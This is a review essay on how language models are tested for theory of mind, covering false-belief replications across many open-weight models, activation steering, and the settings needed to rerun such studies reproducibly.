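Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, tried to improve a model's theory of mind by changing its internal activity. They had one copy of the model read a negotiation, then fed that copy's activity from a chosen layer into a second copy, which answered questions about what the speakers believe, want or intend. In Llama-3-8B, the second copy named one speaker's beliefs correctly 25% of the time with activity from layer 2 and 9% with activity from layer 24. They conclude that models encode mental states mainly in their early layers.

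That conclusion is doubtful because the score was already 24% at layer 0, where the activity is still close to the words themselves. The second copy could be inferring the beliefs from the conversation. Late activity would then score poorly because the first copy has adapted it to predicting the next word, not because information about beliefs is strongest in the early layers.

The method trains small sets of extra parameters in the first copy's early layers until the second copy answers correctly. It is called steering, although it does not add a direction to the activity. After this training, the accuracy of reading one speaker's desires from layer 24 rose from 2% to 51%.

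The model's replies in negotiations also improved. Human judges rated its reasoning about the other speaker at 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.17, compared with 0.31 for a version with extra parameters in many more layers. This is evidence that a model can learn to act on what it infers about a speaker. But the training used labelled examples from the same benchmark as the test, so the gains are weak evidence about how the original model tracks beliefs, or whether it uses anything like a lookback or a router.

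## Do published results hold when the experiment is repeated on other models?

Most of the findings so far have been tested only once, by one team, on a few models. The false-belief experiment that Trott and colleagues ran on GPT-3 is an exception, because four later studies have used the same 192 passages. Three of those studies are from 2026, including one from a separate team.

### People and GPT-3

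In one passage, David and Marta buy wine for a party. David stores it in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he is out or while he watches. The last sentence begins "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". If a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.30 and "fridge" 0.10, the log odds of "garage" over "fridge" are +1.10. Favoring "garage" is right if David is out and wrong if he watches. The log odds don't include the remaining probability of 0.60, which the model gives to other words. Leaving it out made little difference for GPT-3, which got 74.5% of the passages right when Trott and colleagues compared only the two places, and 73.4% when it could answer with any word.

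People got 82.7% right, but that figure covers only 613 of the 1,156 people recruited online. Each person completed one passage and then had to recall where the object had been at the start and at the end. The researchers excluded 513 people who got either recall question wrong and 30 others. Among everyone who named one of the two places, the score was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. Among all participants, it was 55.8%.

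The researchers fixed the exclusion rule in advance, and three-quarters of the wrong recall answers named neither place, which suggests that many of the people who gave them weren't reading. The rule still favours people, because GPT-3's score covers all the passages even though it answered both recall questions correctly on only 86% of them. But attentive people may do better than 82.7%. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, 46 of 51 people made no mistakes on newly written false-belief stories.

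### Forty-one open-weight models

Trott and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with 41 open-weight models from five families. The best score was again 74.5%, from versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters. The average was 56.4%, not far above the 50% that a model would get by always naming the old place.

Only 14 models showed clear evidence of sensitivity, but some of the other 27 may be sensitive too. A few of 41 tests will look significant by chance, so Trott and colleagues required a test statistic of nearly 10, instead of the roughly 4 that would be enough for a single model. When they analysed all 41 models together, the log odds fell by 1.5 on average if the character saw the move, as expected if models are sensitive to what the character saw.

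They also tested seven larger models, and all seven were sensitive, with every test statistic above 6. The threshold for sensitivity was lower in this smaller group, so this result is not quite comparable to the earlier 14 out of 41. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the model in which Prakash and colleagues found lookbacks, scored highest, at 73.4%. It had answered nearly all of their CausalToM questions correctly, but none of those questions involved a false belief, so the lookback study explains how Llama succeeds on an easier task than this one.

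A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 8 percentage points. The trend is only approximate, since the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored higher than the 32-billion-parameter version and all the 70-billion-parameter models. The test format mattered less. Instruction-tuned models averaged 62% when the prompt asked a question and 59.4% when it gave them a sentence to complete, and the best models did no better with the question.

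The original study also tested whether exposure to language could fully explain how people answer. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* (Trott, Michaelov and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind this kind of test. A language model's probabilities measure how predictable a word is from patterns in text. If knowing whether David saw the move added nothing to their predictions of people's answers, patterns in text could account for the human result. Knowing this still improved predictions based on the probabilities from GPT-3, from all 41 open-weight models and from the seven larger ones.

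That result is less informative than it sounds, because a model that gets a quarter of the passages wrong will almost certainly fail to explain some of the answers of people who do better. These models' probabilities cannot fully explain the human answers, but the probabilities of a more accurate model trained only on text might.

### A second team and 17 models

Kouwenhoven and colleagues, at Leiden University, gave the passages to 17 open-weight models, many from newer families such as Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 3. Like the American team, they found that larger models did better overall. But when they looked at true and false beliefs separately, larger models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones.

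Their results for OLMo 2 show the pattern in detail. The table gives the share of correct answers at the end of the main stage of training. Each figure except the averages is based on 48 passages.

| Passage | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| False belief, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
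| True belief, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| Average | 52% | 57% | 64% | 73% |

After the word "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model nearly always named the original location, whether or not the character had seen the move. It would have scored 94% on a test that used only this wording and only false beliefs.

The largest model was more sensitive than the smallest to whether the character had seen the move, but it scored lower on true beliefs because it was more biased towards naming the old place. It named the old place in 68% of all passages, compared with 26% for the smallest model. The largest model did so in 91% of passages where the character had missed the move and 45% of those where he had seen it, while the smallest model's figures were 27% and 24%.

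The two teams found different OLMo 2 models to be best. In the table, the 32-billion-parameter model leads the 13-billion-parameter one by 9 points, but Trott and colleagues found the smaller one ahead. Trott's team tested the released models, which had been through a further stage of training, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues saw no clear change from that stage.

The scoring also differed. In one passage, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study. A model that gives "hall" a probability of 0.30 may be about to write "hallway". Kouwenhoven and colleagues therefore used a correction that amounts to

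p(whole word) ∝ p(its tokens) × p(the next token starts a new word)

If the model has a 50% chance of continuing "hall" into a longer word, the corrected probability of "hall" is 0.15. "Study" needs no correction and stays at 0.20, so the answer changes from the old place to the new one. The American team added up the log probabilities of a word's tokens without this correction. Scoring the same outputs both ways would show how often the correction changes the answer.

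Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested versions of the models with reasoning training. These did better overall, but worse on true beliefs and on false beliefs after the phrase "goes to get". De Haan and colleagues, however, found that reasoning made models more robust. The results are compatible because De Haan and colleagues graded complete replies, while Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured probabilities straight after the passage, before the models could reason.

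Contamination is unlikely to explain the scores of the OLMo models, whose training data is public. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the examples used in later training and found none of the test passages. The web data included copies of the pages that host the passages, but the crawler had not saved the passages themselves. The training data will still have included other stories similar to the Sally and Anne story.

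### Is the effect of "thinks" stronger in larger models?

The original study found that GPT-3 leaned towards the old place after "thinks" and towards the new one after "goes to get". Both teams found the same tendency across their open-weight models. Trott and colleagues also found it when they reanalysed the human answers. "Thinks" nearly tripled the odds that a person would name the old place, compared with "goes to get". This effect was near the middle of the range found across the models.

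Both teams suggest the same explanation. Someone who is sure that the wine is in the fridge would normally say that David "knows" it is there, so "thinks" hints that he may be wrong. A model could learn this from text, where "thinks" often introduces a mistaken belief. Patterns in language could then explain this part of how people answer, though they don't yet explain the effect of what David saw.

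The teams disagree about size. Trott and colleagues found that the effect of "thinks" was stronger in larger models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found it equally strong at all sizes, and point out that the other team tested additional models. A likelier reason is that the two teams measured different things. The first team measured how much "thinks" raised the share of answers naming the old place, and the second measured how much it changed the share of correct answers. A push towards the old place produces more correct answers about false beliefs and fewer about true ones, so in the second measure it partly cancels out. The OLMo 2 results above give very different pictures depending on the measure:

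| Change after "thinks", in percentage points | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers naming the old place | +3 | +42 | +55 | +27 |
| Correct answers | +1 | +10 | −16 | −13 |

At 13 billion parameters, the word "thinks" moves more than half of all answers to the old place but changes accuracy by only 16 points. The Leiden team's regression could settle the matter by instead estimating how quickly "thinks" widens the gap between scores on true and false beliefs as models grow.

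The scale used for model size may also have contributed. Trott and colleagues used the logarithm of the number of parameters, so an increase from 1 to 10 billion counts as much as one from 10 to 100 billion. Kouwenhoven and colleagues used the number of parameters in billions, which gives the first increase a tenth of the weight of the second. In OLMo 2, the effect grows most between 1 and 13 billion parameters and then shrinks, a pattern that a straight line fitted to the number of parameters in billions would largely miss.

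The American team also fitted a separate regression to each model, which gives extreme estimates when a model answers almost every passage of one kind in the same way. Their strongest estimate implies that "thinks" multiplied the odds of naming the old place by more than 100,000, and a few such values could create or exaggerate a trend. The Leiden team fitted one regression to all its models, so its analysis is less vulnerable to outliers. Running both analyses on one set of answers would take little work.

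### The "think" vector

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tried to produce the effect in OLMo 2 7B Instruct by changing the model's internal activity (activation steering). Their "think" vector is the difference in activity at the last token between passages that end with "thinks" and otherwise identical ones that end with "goes to get". Adding this vector should make the model answer as if the passage had said "thinks". They computed the vector for each of the 12 scenarios from the other 11, so that it could not carry information about the scenario being tested.

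| Passage | Accuracy with the vector added | Accuracy with the vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | rises | falls |
| False belief, "thinks" | falls | falls |
| True belief, "goes to get" | falls | rises |
| True belief, "thinks" | hardly changes | rises |

Six of the eight results are what we would expect if the vector pushed the model towards or away from the old location. The clearest exception is that adding the vector to false-belief passages that already say "thinks" made the model do worse. The model was already close to its best on those passages, and the researchers suggest that a redundant push disrupted it.

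They compared the steered model with the unsteered one, not with a model steered in random directions as Sahin and colleagues did. But a random disturbance would be unlikely to raise and lower accuracy in this pattern. It is less certain that the vector represents "thinks" in particular, because the two sentences also differ in other words ("in the" and "from the"). Subtracting the vector moves answers towards the new place, which raises accuracy on true beliefs and lowers it on false ones, so it does not make the model better at tracking beliefs.

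### When the behaviour appears in training

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) gave the passages to models saved at different points in training. They compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family trained on less than a tenth as much text. The Pythia models stayed at chance even at 12 billion parameters. The smallest OLMo 2 model also stayed at chance, despite training on 4 trillion tokens. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and the improvement came late in training.

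Rivière and colleagues conclude that a model needs both size and enough training. The two families also differ in other ways, such as their training text, so comparing them gives weak evidence about the effect of the amount of training. The saved versions of a single OLMo 2 model give better evidence because they share the same size and design.

Late in the training of the 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy suddenly rose on false-belief passages with "goes to get", which Rivière and colleagues consider the most informative about tracking beliefs. At about the same time, accuracy suddenly fell on true-belief passages with "thinks". In both cases the model named the old place more often, so a stronger bias toward the old place could have caused both changes. The rise is therefore not clear evidence that the model had become better at tracking beliefs.

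They also asked about Marta, who moved the wine to the fridge herself and so must believe that it is there. Yet the model favoured the garage when the passage ended "Marta thinks the wine is in the". It leaned more towards the garage if David had missed the move, although what David saw has no bearing on Marta's belief. A model with a separate record for each character should not mix them up like this.

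The same model correctly answered questions about where the object was at the start and at the end, and who had moved it. But when asked who had first put it away, it tended to answer with the person who moved it later. These failures were found in one model that had not been instruction-tuned, so they may not occur in the models people use.

### What counts as a replication?

These studies repeat different parts of the original experiment. *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024) had earlier included the passages in a set of six theory-of-mind tests. The table also includes Ullman's response to Kosinski, for comparison.

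| Study | Models | Test items | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | mainly the same GPT-3 model | same | same |
| Trott and colleagues (2026) | new | same | same |
| Kouwenhoven and colleagues | new | same | same |
| Rivière and colleagues | new, at many stages of training | same, plus new questions | none |
| Ullman, on Kosinski's stories | same | altered | none |

Lecture slides from Psicostat describe the philosopher Edouard Machery's strict definition of replication, in which a study draws a new sample, usually of people, and keeps the treatment and the measure fixed. A study that changes either is an extension or a "conceptual" replication. If models take the place of people, the 2026 study of 41 models is a replication in the strict sense. Ullman did roughly the reverse, keeping the model and changing the stories.

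FORRT, an organisation that promotes open and reproducible research, defines replication more broadly, to include conceptual replications. Its online Replication Atlas pairs published findings with attempts to repeat them. The entry for Kosinski's study lists one replication, by Ullman, with the outcome "failed". As evidence it quotes Ullman's statement that small variations "turn the results on their head".

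Ullman tested the robustness of Kosinski's result, and his study is not a failed replication. The model passed the original popcorn story but failed on altered versions. This challenges Kosinski's interpretation of the scores but leaves the scores themselves unchallenged.

The way papers are added to the database may explain the label. According to Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, in *Did you know this study was replicated?*, software looks for papers whose title or abstract describes them as replications, a language model helps to extract the outcome, and two people check each entry. Ullman's abstract uses the word "replication" to mean reproducing human reasoning in machines. Weinerova and colleagues mention such alternative meanings as a known difficulty.

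FORRT advises readers to treat the labels only as a starting point, since a replication can fail because it used different materials as well as because the original finding was false. FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?* adds that coverage is incomplete and that a record should not be read as a final judgment on a paper.

### Twelve scenarios and no frontier models

All 192 passages come from 12 scenarios in which someone moves an object from one place to another, so an oddity in one scenario affects 16 passages and will recur in every study that uses them, however many models it tests. The human answers come from a single experiment, and none of the later studies collected new ones. The 2026 studies are good evidence that the effects of model size and of the word "thinks" hold across many open-weight models, but much weaker evidence that these effects hold for other kinds of false-belief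 story.

None of the 2026 studies included the strongest closed models. Trott and colleagues left them out because providers disclose too little about how these models were trained and what tools they use. That makes sense for a study of what a model can learn from text alone, and the researchers accept that closed models would plausibly do better. The largest models in these studies have about 70 billion parameters and date from 2025 or earlier, so their failure to match people is weak evidence about the models in use at the end of 2026.

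## What does it take to rerun a published study?

Other teams could test new models on the 192 false-belief passages because the passages are public. A rerun also requires the same model version, code and settings, because otherwise a different result could have many causes. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the lookback study, the study of photographs and Python lists, StorySim or the 2026 study of 41 models. But researchers have rerun a similar study of a different ability, and their account shows how much work it takes.

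### A reproduction from start to finish

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeated experiments that Ortu and colleagues published in 2024. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall the fact and answer "Apple", or copy the earlier sentence and answer "Google". Ortu and colleagues found that a few attention heads largely determine which answer the model gives. Some of these heads lower the score of the word they attend to. In GPT-2 small, multiplying two heads' attention to the copied word by five raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%.

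The code was public, but it was spread over several branches of the repository, and many scripts needed substantial changes before they worked. Dotsinski and colleagues also fixed coding errors that had produced mismatched results. They then checked the prompts, which Ortu and colleagues had described as ones that the model completes correctly when the "Redefine" sentence is absent. That was true of 9,137 of the 10,000 prompts for Pythia 6.9B, but only 5,179 of the 10,000 for GPT-2 small. Dotsinski and colleagues pooled the two sets and filtered them again for each model.

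With the corrected data, the main findings held for both models. Boosting the same two heads in GPT-2 small raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%, so the faulty filter had made little difference to this result. Ortu and colleagues had also concluded that models store the fact at the subject of the sentence ("iPhone"). For Pythia, neither the new measurements nor the original ones support this, so a rerun can reproduce a study's numbers and still count against its interpretation of them.

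Llama 3.1 8B, which was not in the original study, gave a weaker result. Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that strongly favoured copying, and changing the most influential heads raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Llama may spread copying over more heads. The method may also have missed important heads, because it reads a model's intermediate activity as if it came from the last layer, which can be unreliable in larger models.

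They also varied the prompts. Replacing "Redefine" with "Review" or "Validate" made little difference before the intervention, but afterward the share of factual answers was 31% with "Review" and 50% with "Validate". Asking a question instead ("What company developed iPhone?") produced about 50% factual answers without the intervention, though on a somewhat different set of prompts.

The most damaging discovery was that more than half of the GPT-2 prompts concerned vehicles or electronics, and nearly all of these asked which company makes a product whose name gives the answer away, such as the "Honda Aviator". Vehicles and electronics were also two of the only three subject categories in which the intervention produced a majority of factual answers. A team that reran the original prompts without reading them would have confirmed the result without noticing this problem.

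The final runs took 57 hours on a machine with one high-end graphics processor (GPU). Tests and failed runs took another 40.5 hours, or about two-fifths of the total.

### Which model was it?

Models with similar names can score very differently. Prakash and colleagues tested 15 models on their CausalToM stories. When the stories did not mention who could see whom, Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 35% of the questions right and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 72%. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B got 28%, and the instruction-tuned version got 95%. A paper that mentions only "Llama 8B" or "Qwen 7B" does not identify the model well enough for a rerun.

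Even a model's full name can be ambiguous, because the owner of an open-weight model can upload corrected files under the same name. Hugging Face, the website that hosts most of these models, gives each version of the files its own identifier, and quoting that identifier shows exactly which version a study used.

Studies of closed models are harder to rerun because the provider can withdraw or change the model. OpenAI has already withdrawn the GPT-3 model used in the original study of the 192 passages and one of the two models that Pi and colleagues tested. GPT-4's score on FANToM's strictest measure fell by almost half between June and October 2023, although the version name stayed the same. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI changed the model or the software around it. Using a dated version name reduces this risk, but only the provider can guarantee that nothing has changed.

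Running an open-weight model on someone else's servers brings back part of the problem, because the provider chooses the software and often the numerical precision, and may change either.

### What text did the model receive?

The prompt printed in a paper may not be all the text the model received. Developers train instruction-tuned models on conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins and ends. Software adds these markers according to a chat template, and some templates also insert a default instruction at the start. Two teams that copy the same story from a paper can therefore send different text to the model.

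The added text can receive a lot of attention. Sahin and colleagues measured where the answer-retrieving heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct attend when they process false-belief stories. Only 34% of the attention went to the correct location, while 44% went to the opening system text and the end of the prompt (the instruction to answer briefly and the template's closing markers). A different template would therefore change much of what these heads attend to, though the measurements do not show that it would change the answers.

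The template also affects where researchers intervene. Sahin and colleagues swapped activity at the last token of the prompt, which in a chat template is normally part of the formatting. Prakash and colleagues also made several of their swaps at the last token, but their prompt ends with the colon after "Answer". Anyone who combines the two methods on Qwen, which both studies used, will have to choose one format and check that both original results still hold in it.

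Prompt wording also affects results, and Ullman's accidental double space is an extreme example. Getachew and Saparov tried 12 sets of instructions for StorySim, partly to stop GPT-4 from replying that there was not enough information. Most performed about equally well, but where there were large differences, the prompt they chose did substantially better than the alternatives. A team that writes its own reasonable instructions should therefore expect the same score or a lower one.

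Trott and colleagues got a small gain from asking instruction-tuned models a question, but they seem to have added each model's chat template at the same time, so the gain can't be attributed to the question alone.

### Temperature

When a model writes a reply, software chooses each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The temperature T controls how random the choice is:

p(token) ∝ exp(logit / T)

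If the logit for "box" is 1.1 higher than the logit for "basket" and no other word is likely, the model answers "box" 75% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 90% of the time at 0.5. At 0, the software always picks "box".

The sampling temperature can change a benchmark score considerably. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, giving the right one a probability of 75% on 80 of 100 stories and the wrong one a probability of 75% on the other 20. It will average 65% at a temperature of 1 and score 80% at a temperature of 0. The effect is small if the model is nearly certain of its answers. Getachew and Saparov used a temperature of 1.0 for StorySim, and when they tried other temperatures with GPT-4, the score stayed about the same or fell.

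A model's answers can also vary between runs even when its average score does not. In the example above, two runs at a temperature of 1 would have the same average score but agree on only about 63% of the stories. This affects one of the StorySim results, in which GPT-5.4 apparently answered the belief question correctly in 10 of the 19 stories where it failed the matching question about events. At a temperature of 1.0, some of those failures could be chance errors on questions that it usually gets right. Asking each question several times would show how many were.

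Studies that compare the probabilities of two fixed answers, as Trott and colleagues did, avoid the problem because they do not sample a reply.

### Precision, and what still varies at temperature zero

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision. FP32 uses 32 bits for each number, FP16 uses 16, and FP8 and INT8 use eight. Using fewer bits saves memory but rounds each number more coarsely. The rounding shifts the logits slightly, which changes the answer only if two words were nearly tied.

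Prakash and colleagues used a different precision for each model, and memory probably explains why. They had two GPUs with 80 GB each.

| Model | Precision | Memory for the parameters alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | FP32 | about 59 GB |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | FP16 | about 140 GB |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | INT8 | about 405 GB |

The largest model would not have fitted even at INT8, so they ran it remotely through NDIF, a research service that lets outsiders read and alter the internal activity of large models. All three models showed the same overall pattern, which suggests that the lookback result does not depend on one level of precision. But the 405B model scored 88% on the stories without visibility statements, compared with 95% for the 70B model. The difference could come from the model or from the coarser rounding, and only running the same model at two precisions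 could show which.

Rounding also explains why a model can give different answers at a temperature of 0. The result of adding several rounded numbers depends on the order. FP16 cannot represent 2,049, so

(2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048, but 2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,050

The same prompt can produce slightly different logits from one run to the next, because a GPU splits long sums into parts, and how it splits them can depend on the hardware, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are nearly tied, the likelier one may change. The top candidates for a one-word answer are seldom that close, but a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens, and one early change can change the rest of its reasoning.

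Kosinski saw slight variation of this kind. None of the four newer studies reports how often a model changes its answer when given the same prompt twice, so it is unclear how much of a small difference between two runs could come from this variation. Measuring it would only require sending the same prompts again.

### From a reply to a score

Researchers have to decide how to score replies that contain no answer, such as GPT-4's refusals and R1's unfinished reasoning in StorySim. If a model names the right room in 60 stories, a wrong one in 20 and no room in 20, it scores 60% if missing answers count as wrong and 75% if they are left out. The limit on reply length is also a setting that can affect the score, since R1 might have finished some of its answers under a higher limit.

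The reproduction by Dotsinski and colleagues contains a real case. After the intervention, 94% of GPT-2's answers to the reworded questions were factual. But that is a share of the answers that were either factual or copied. For 1,403 of the 4,329 prompts, the model's top choice was some other word, and if these count, the share is 64%. (Dotsinski and colleagues point out the missing answers beside the figure.)

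Scores based on probabilities also need a rule, for example on whether the probability of "hall" includes cases where the model would go on to write "hallway".

A rerun has to use the same version of the answer key as the original study. Chung and colleagues dropped 50 faulty questions from BigToM, and a score that leaves those questions out is not comparable with one that includes them, even if both papers call the benchmark BigToM.

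Analysis settings can matter as much as model settings. Sahin and colleagues tried eight strengths when they steered Qwen's activity on true-belief stories. At a strength of 4, the model switched to the other location in 31% of the stories and named neither location in 4%. At a strength of 6, it switched in only 11% and named neither in 59%. Someone who reran the experiment at the higher strength would conclude that steering mostly stops the model from naming either location. Choosing 4 was sensible, but the researchers chose it using the same 225 stories that they used for the results, so the effect might be somewhat smaller on new stories.

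### Testing only what the model got right

Prakash and colleagues had a good reason to discard the stories that the model got wrong, because a changed answer is hard to interpret if the original was already wrong. But a model that answered 95% of all stories correctly and one that answered only 50% correctly could both get a perfect swap score, and a rerun with the same filter would confirm the score without revealing the difference.

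The filter can also let lucky guesses through. Suppose a model follows 60% of the stories and guesses between two answers on the rest. It will get about 80% right, and a quarter of its correct answers will be lucky guesses. This matters little for Llama on CausalToM, where guessing would seldom work, but it would matter for a weaker model or a question with two options.

A rerun may also change which stories pass the filter, because a different precision or template can change a few of the model's answers. Publishing the excluded stories and the model's answers to them solves this problem.

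Sahin and colleagues kept only "valid" pairs of prompts. They do not appear to define "valid", but it presumably means that the model answered both prompts correctly. For Qwen, each group had between 129 and 198 pairs left. For Gemma, one group had only 49. The averages weight all groups equally, so each pair in that group counts about four times as much as a pair in the largest group.

### Random seeds

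A seed is a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. In these studies, random choices can determine the names and objects in a story, which stories the researchers use, the order of those stories in training, and the random directions used as controls. With the same seed and software, another team gets the same choices. Setting a seed does not remove the rounding differences described above, and providers of closed models may not let users set one.

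Running a study with several seeds shows how much these choices matter. Prakash and colleagues gave each model ten sets of 100 CausalToM questions. Llama-3-70B-Instruct averaged 95.2% without visibility statements, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points between sets. Chance in the choice of questions would by itself produce about

√(0.952 × 0.048 / 100) = 2.1 points

so there is no sign of any further source of variation. It also means that a rerun on 100 new questions could easily score 92% or 98%.

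### How far chance could move the results

A confidence interval shows how much a score might differ on other items of the same kind. For a share p of n items, a common formula for the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

ChatGPT-4 solved 30 of Kosinski's 40 tasks (75%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 86%. If it solved 26 of 40 newly written tasks (65%), that would be consistent with the original result. GPT-3.5-turbo solved only eight of the original tasks (20%), with an interval of about 11% to 35%. The two intervals are far apart, so the difference between the models is secure.

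This interval applies to new tasks. A rerun uses the same 40 tasks, so it should give nearly the same score, and a drop from 30 to 26 would need an explanation.

A swap with a perfect score may also have a true success rate below 100%. If it works on a share r of all possible story pairs, the chance that it works on all 80 tested pairs is r⁸⁰. That chance is 2.5% when r is 95.5%, the lower end of the 95% interval. At that rate, a replication with 80 new pairs would have three or four failures on average, which would not contradict the lookback study.

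These calculations assume that the items are independent, and many are not. If the 192 passages were independent, the best models' score on them would have a margin of error of about 6 points. If the 16 versions of each scenario tend to succeed or fail together, with a correlation of 0.2 (a made-up figure), the passages carry only as much information as

192 / (1 + 15 × 0.2) = 48

independent ones, and the margin grows to about 12 points. The intervals that Sahin and colleagues give for how well two sets of head scores combine have a related limit. They show how the result depends on which attention heads the analysis includes and, as the researchers acknowledge, do not measure uncertainty about new stories. With only three story templates, that uncertainty could be large.

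StorySim tested each model on 100 stories when it compared questions about beliefs with questions about events. For two scores near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, so the 9-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 could be due to chance. Since both models read the same stories, comparing their answers story by story might be more precise, and the released answers should make this possible without rerunning either model.

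### What four studies have released

The table lists what the researchers say they have released and what is missing or unclear in their papers.

| Study | Released | Settings given | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | Stories, templates, scripts, full prompts, hyperparameters and seeds | Precision of each model; two 80 GB A100 GPUs; NDIF for the 405B model | Exact version of the model files; where Qwen ran |
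| Sahin and colleagues | Code and data for every figure and table; example prompts | Head selection; steering strengths; number of pairs | Precision; hardware; what makes a pair valid |
| Getachew and Saparov | Stories, model outputs, code for generating stories and extracting answers; 12 prompts | Temperature 1.0; FP8; dates of access | Which provider ran which open-weight model; limit on reply length; one date |
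| Trott and colleagues (2026) | Passages and human answers, already public; code and data promised | Model families; software library; local hardware; scoring rule | Precision; whether the promised files are out |

The lookback study is the best documented. The project page by Prakash and colleagues links to the code, and their GitHub repository has installation instructions and a history of 265 commits (saved changes). The repository's description mentions the two Llama models but not Qwen. The paper is also inconsistent about where the Qwen experiments ran, placing them on the team's own GPUs in one passage and on NDIF in another. This inconsistency would matter if the two setups used different precision or software. A team with two 80 GB GPUs could attempt the main Llama experiments, and the researchers say that NDIF can run them for people without such hardware.

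Sahin and colleagues studied smaller models, so a rerun should need less memory. They don't state the numerical precision they used. Rounding directly affects their measurements, which are changes in logits, but the main effects are so large that the choice of precision is unlikely to determine whether they appear.

The saved outputs are the most useful part of the StorySim release, because anyone can use them to check the scoring even after a provider has withdrawn a model. Repeating the model runs will be harder. StorySim used OpenAI's service for GPT models and either TogetherAI or OpenRouter for the others. The paper says that models ran at FP8 precision, which presumably applies only to open-weight models, since OpenAI's customers cannot choose the precision. It dates GPT-5.4 to March 21, 2026 and the other models in the same comparison to no later than May 31. The date it gives for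 the model versions in the remaining experiments, October 5, 2026, is probably a mistake, because it is later than the paper itself.

The language model GPT-4o-mini also paraphrased some of the StorySim stories at a temperature of 1.3. Running the generator again would produce different wording, so an exact rerun has to start from the saved text.

Trott and colleagues promised to put their materials on GitHub after the paper's anonymous review. Much of the experiment can be rebuilt without those materials, because the passages, the human answers and the models are public. However, the team ran the seven larger models on Hugging Face's servers, and these would be harder to match exactly than the 41 they ran themselves.

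### The least a new study should publish

A full record need not be large. For the 41 models and 192 passages, it would consist of 7,872 pairs of log probabilities, which fit in a spreadsheet. With that file, anyone could apply both teams' analyses of the word "thinks" to the same answers. A new study should publish at least:

- the full name of each model and the identifier of its files, or for a closed model the dated version name, the provider and the dates of access
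- the main result on at least one open-weight model, so that a rerun remains possible after a closed model is withdrawn
- the exact text sent to the model, including everything the chat template added
- the temperature, the limit on reply length, the numerical precision, the hardware and the software versions
- every raw reply or probability, the code that turned it into a score, and the rule for refusals and unfinished answers
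- every item and its answer key, including the items the researchers excluded and the reason for each exclusion
- the seeds, the number of repeated runs, and how often the answer changed when the prompt did not
- the other prompts, attention heads and steering strengths that the researchers tried, with their results
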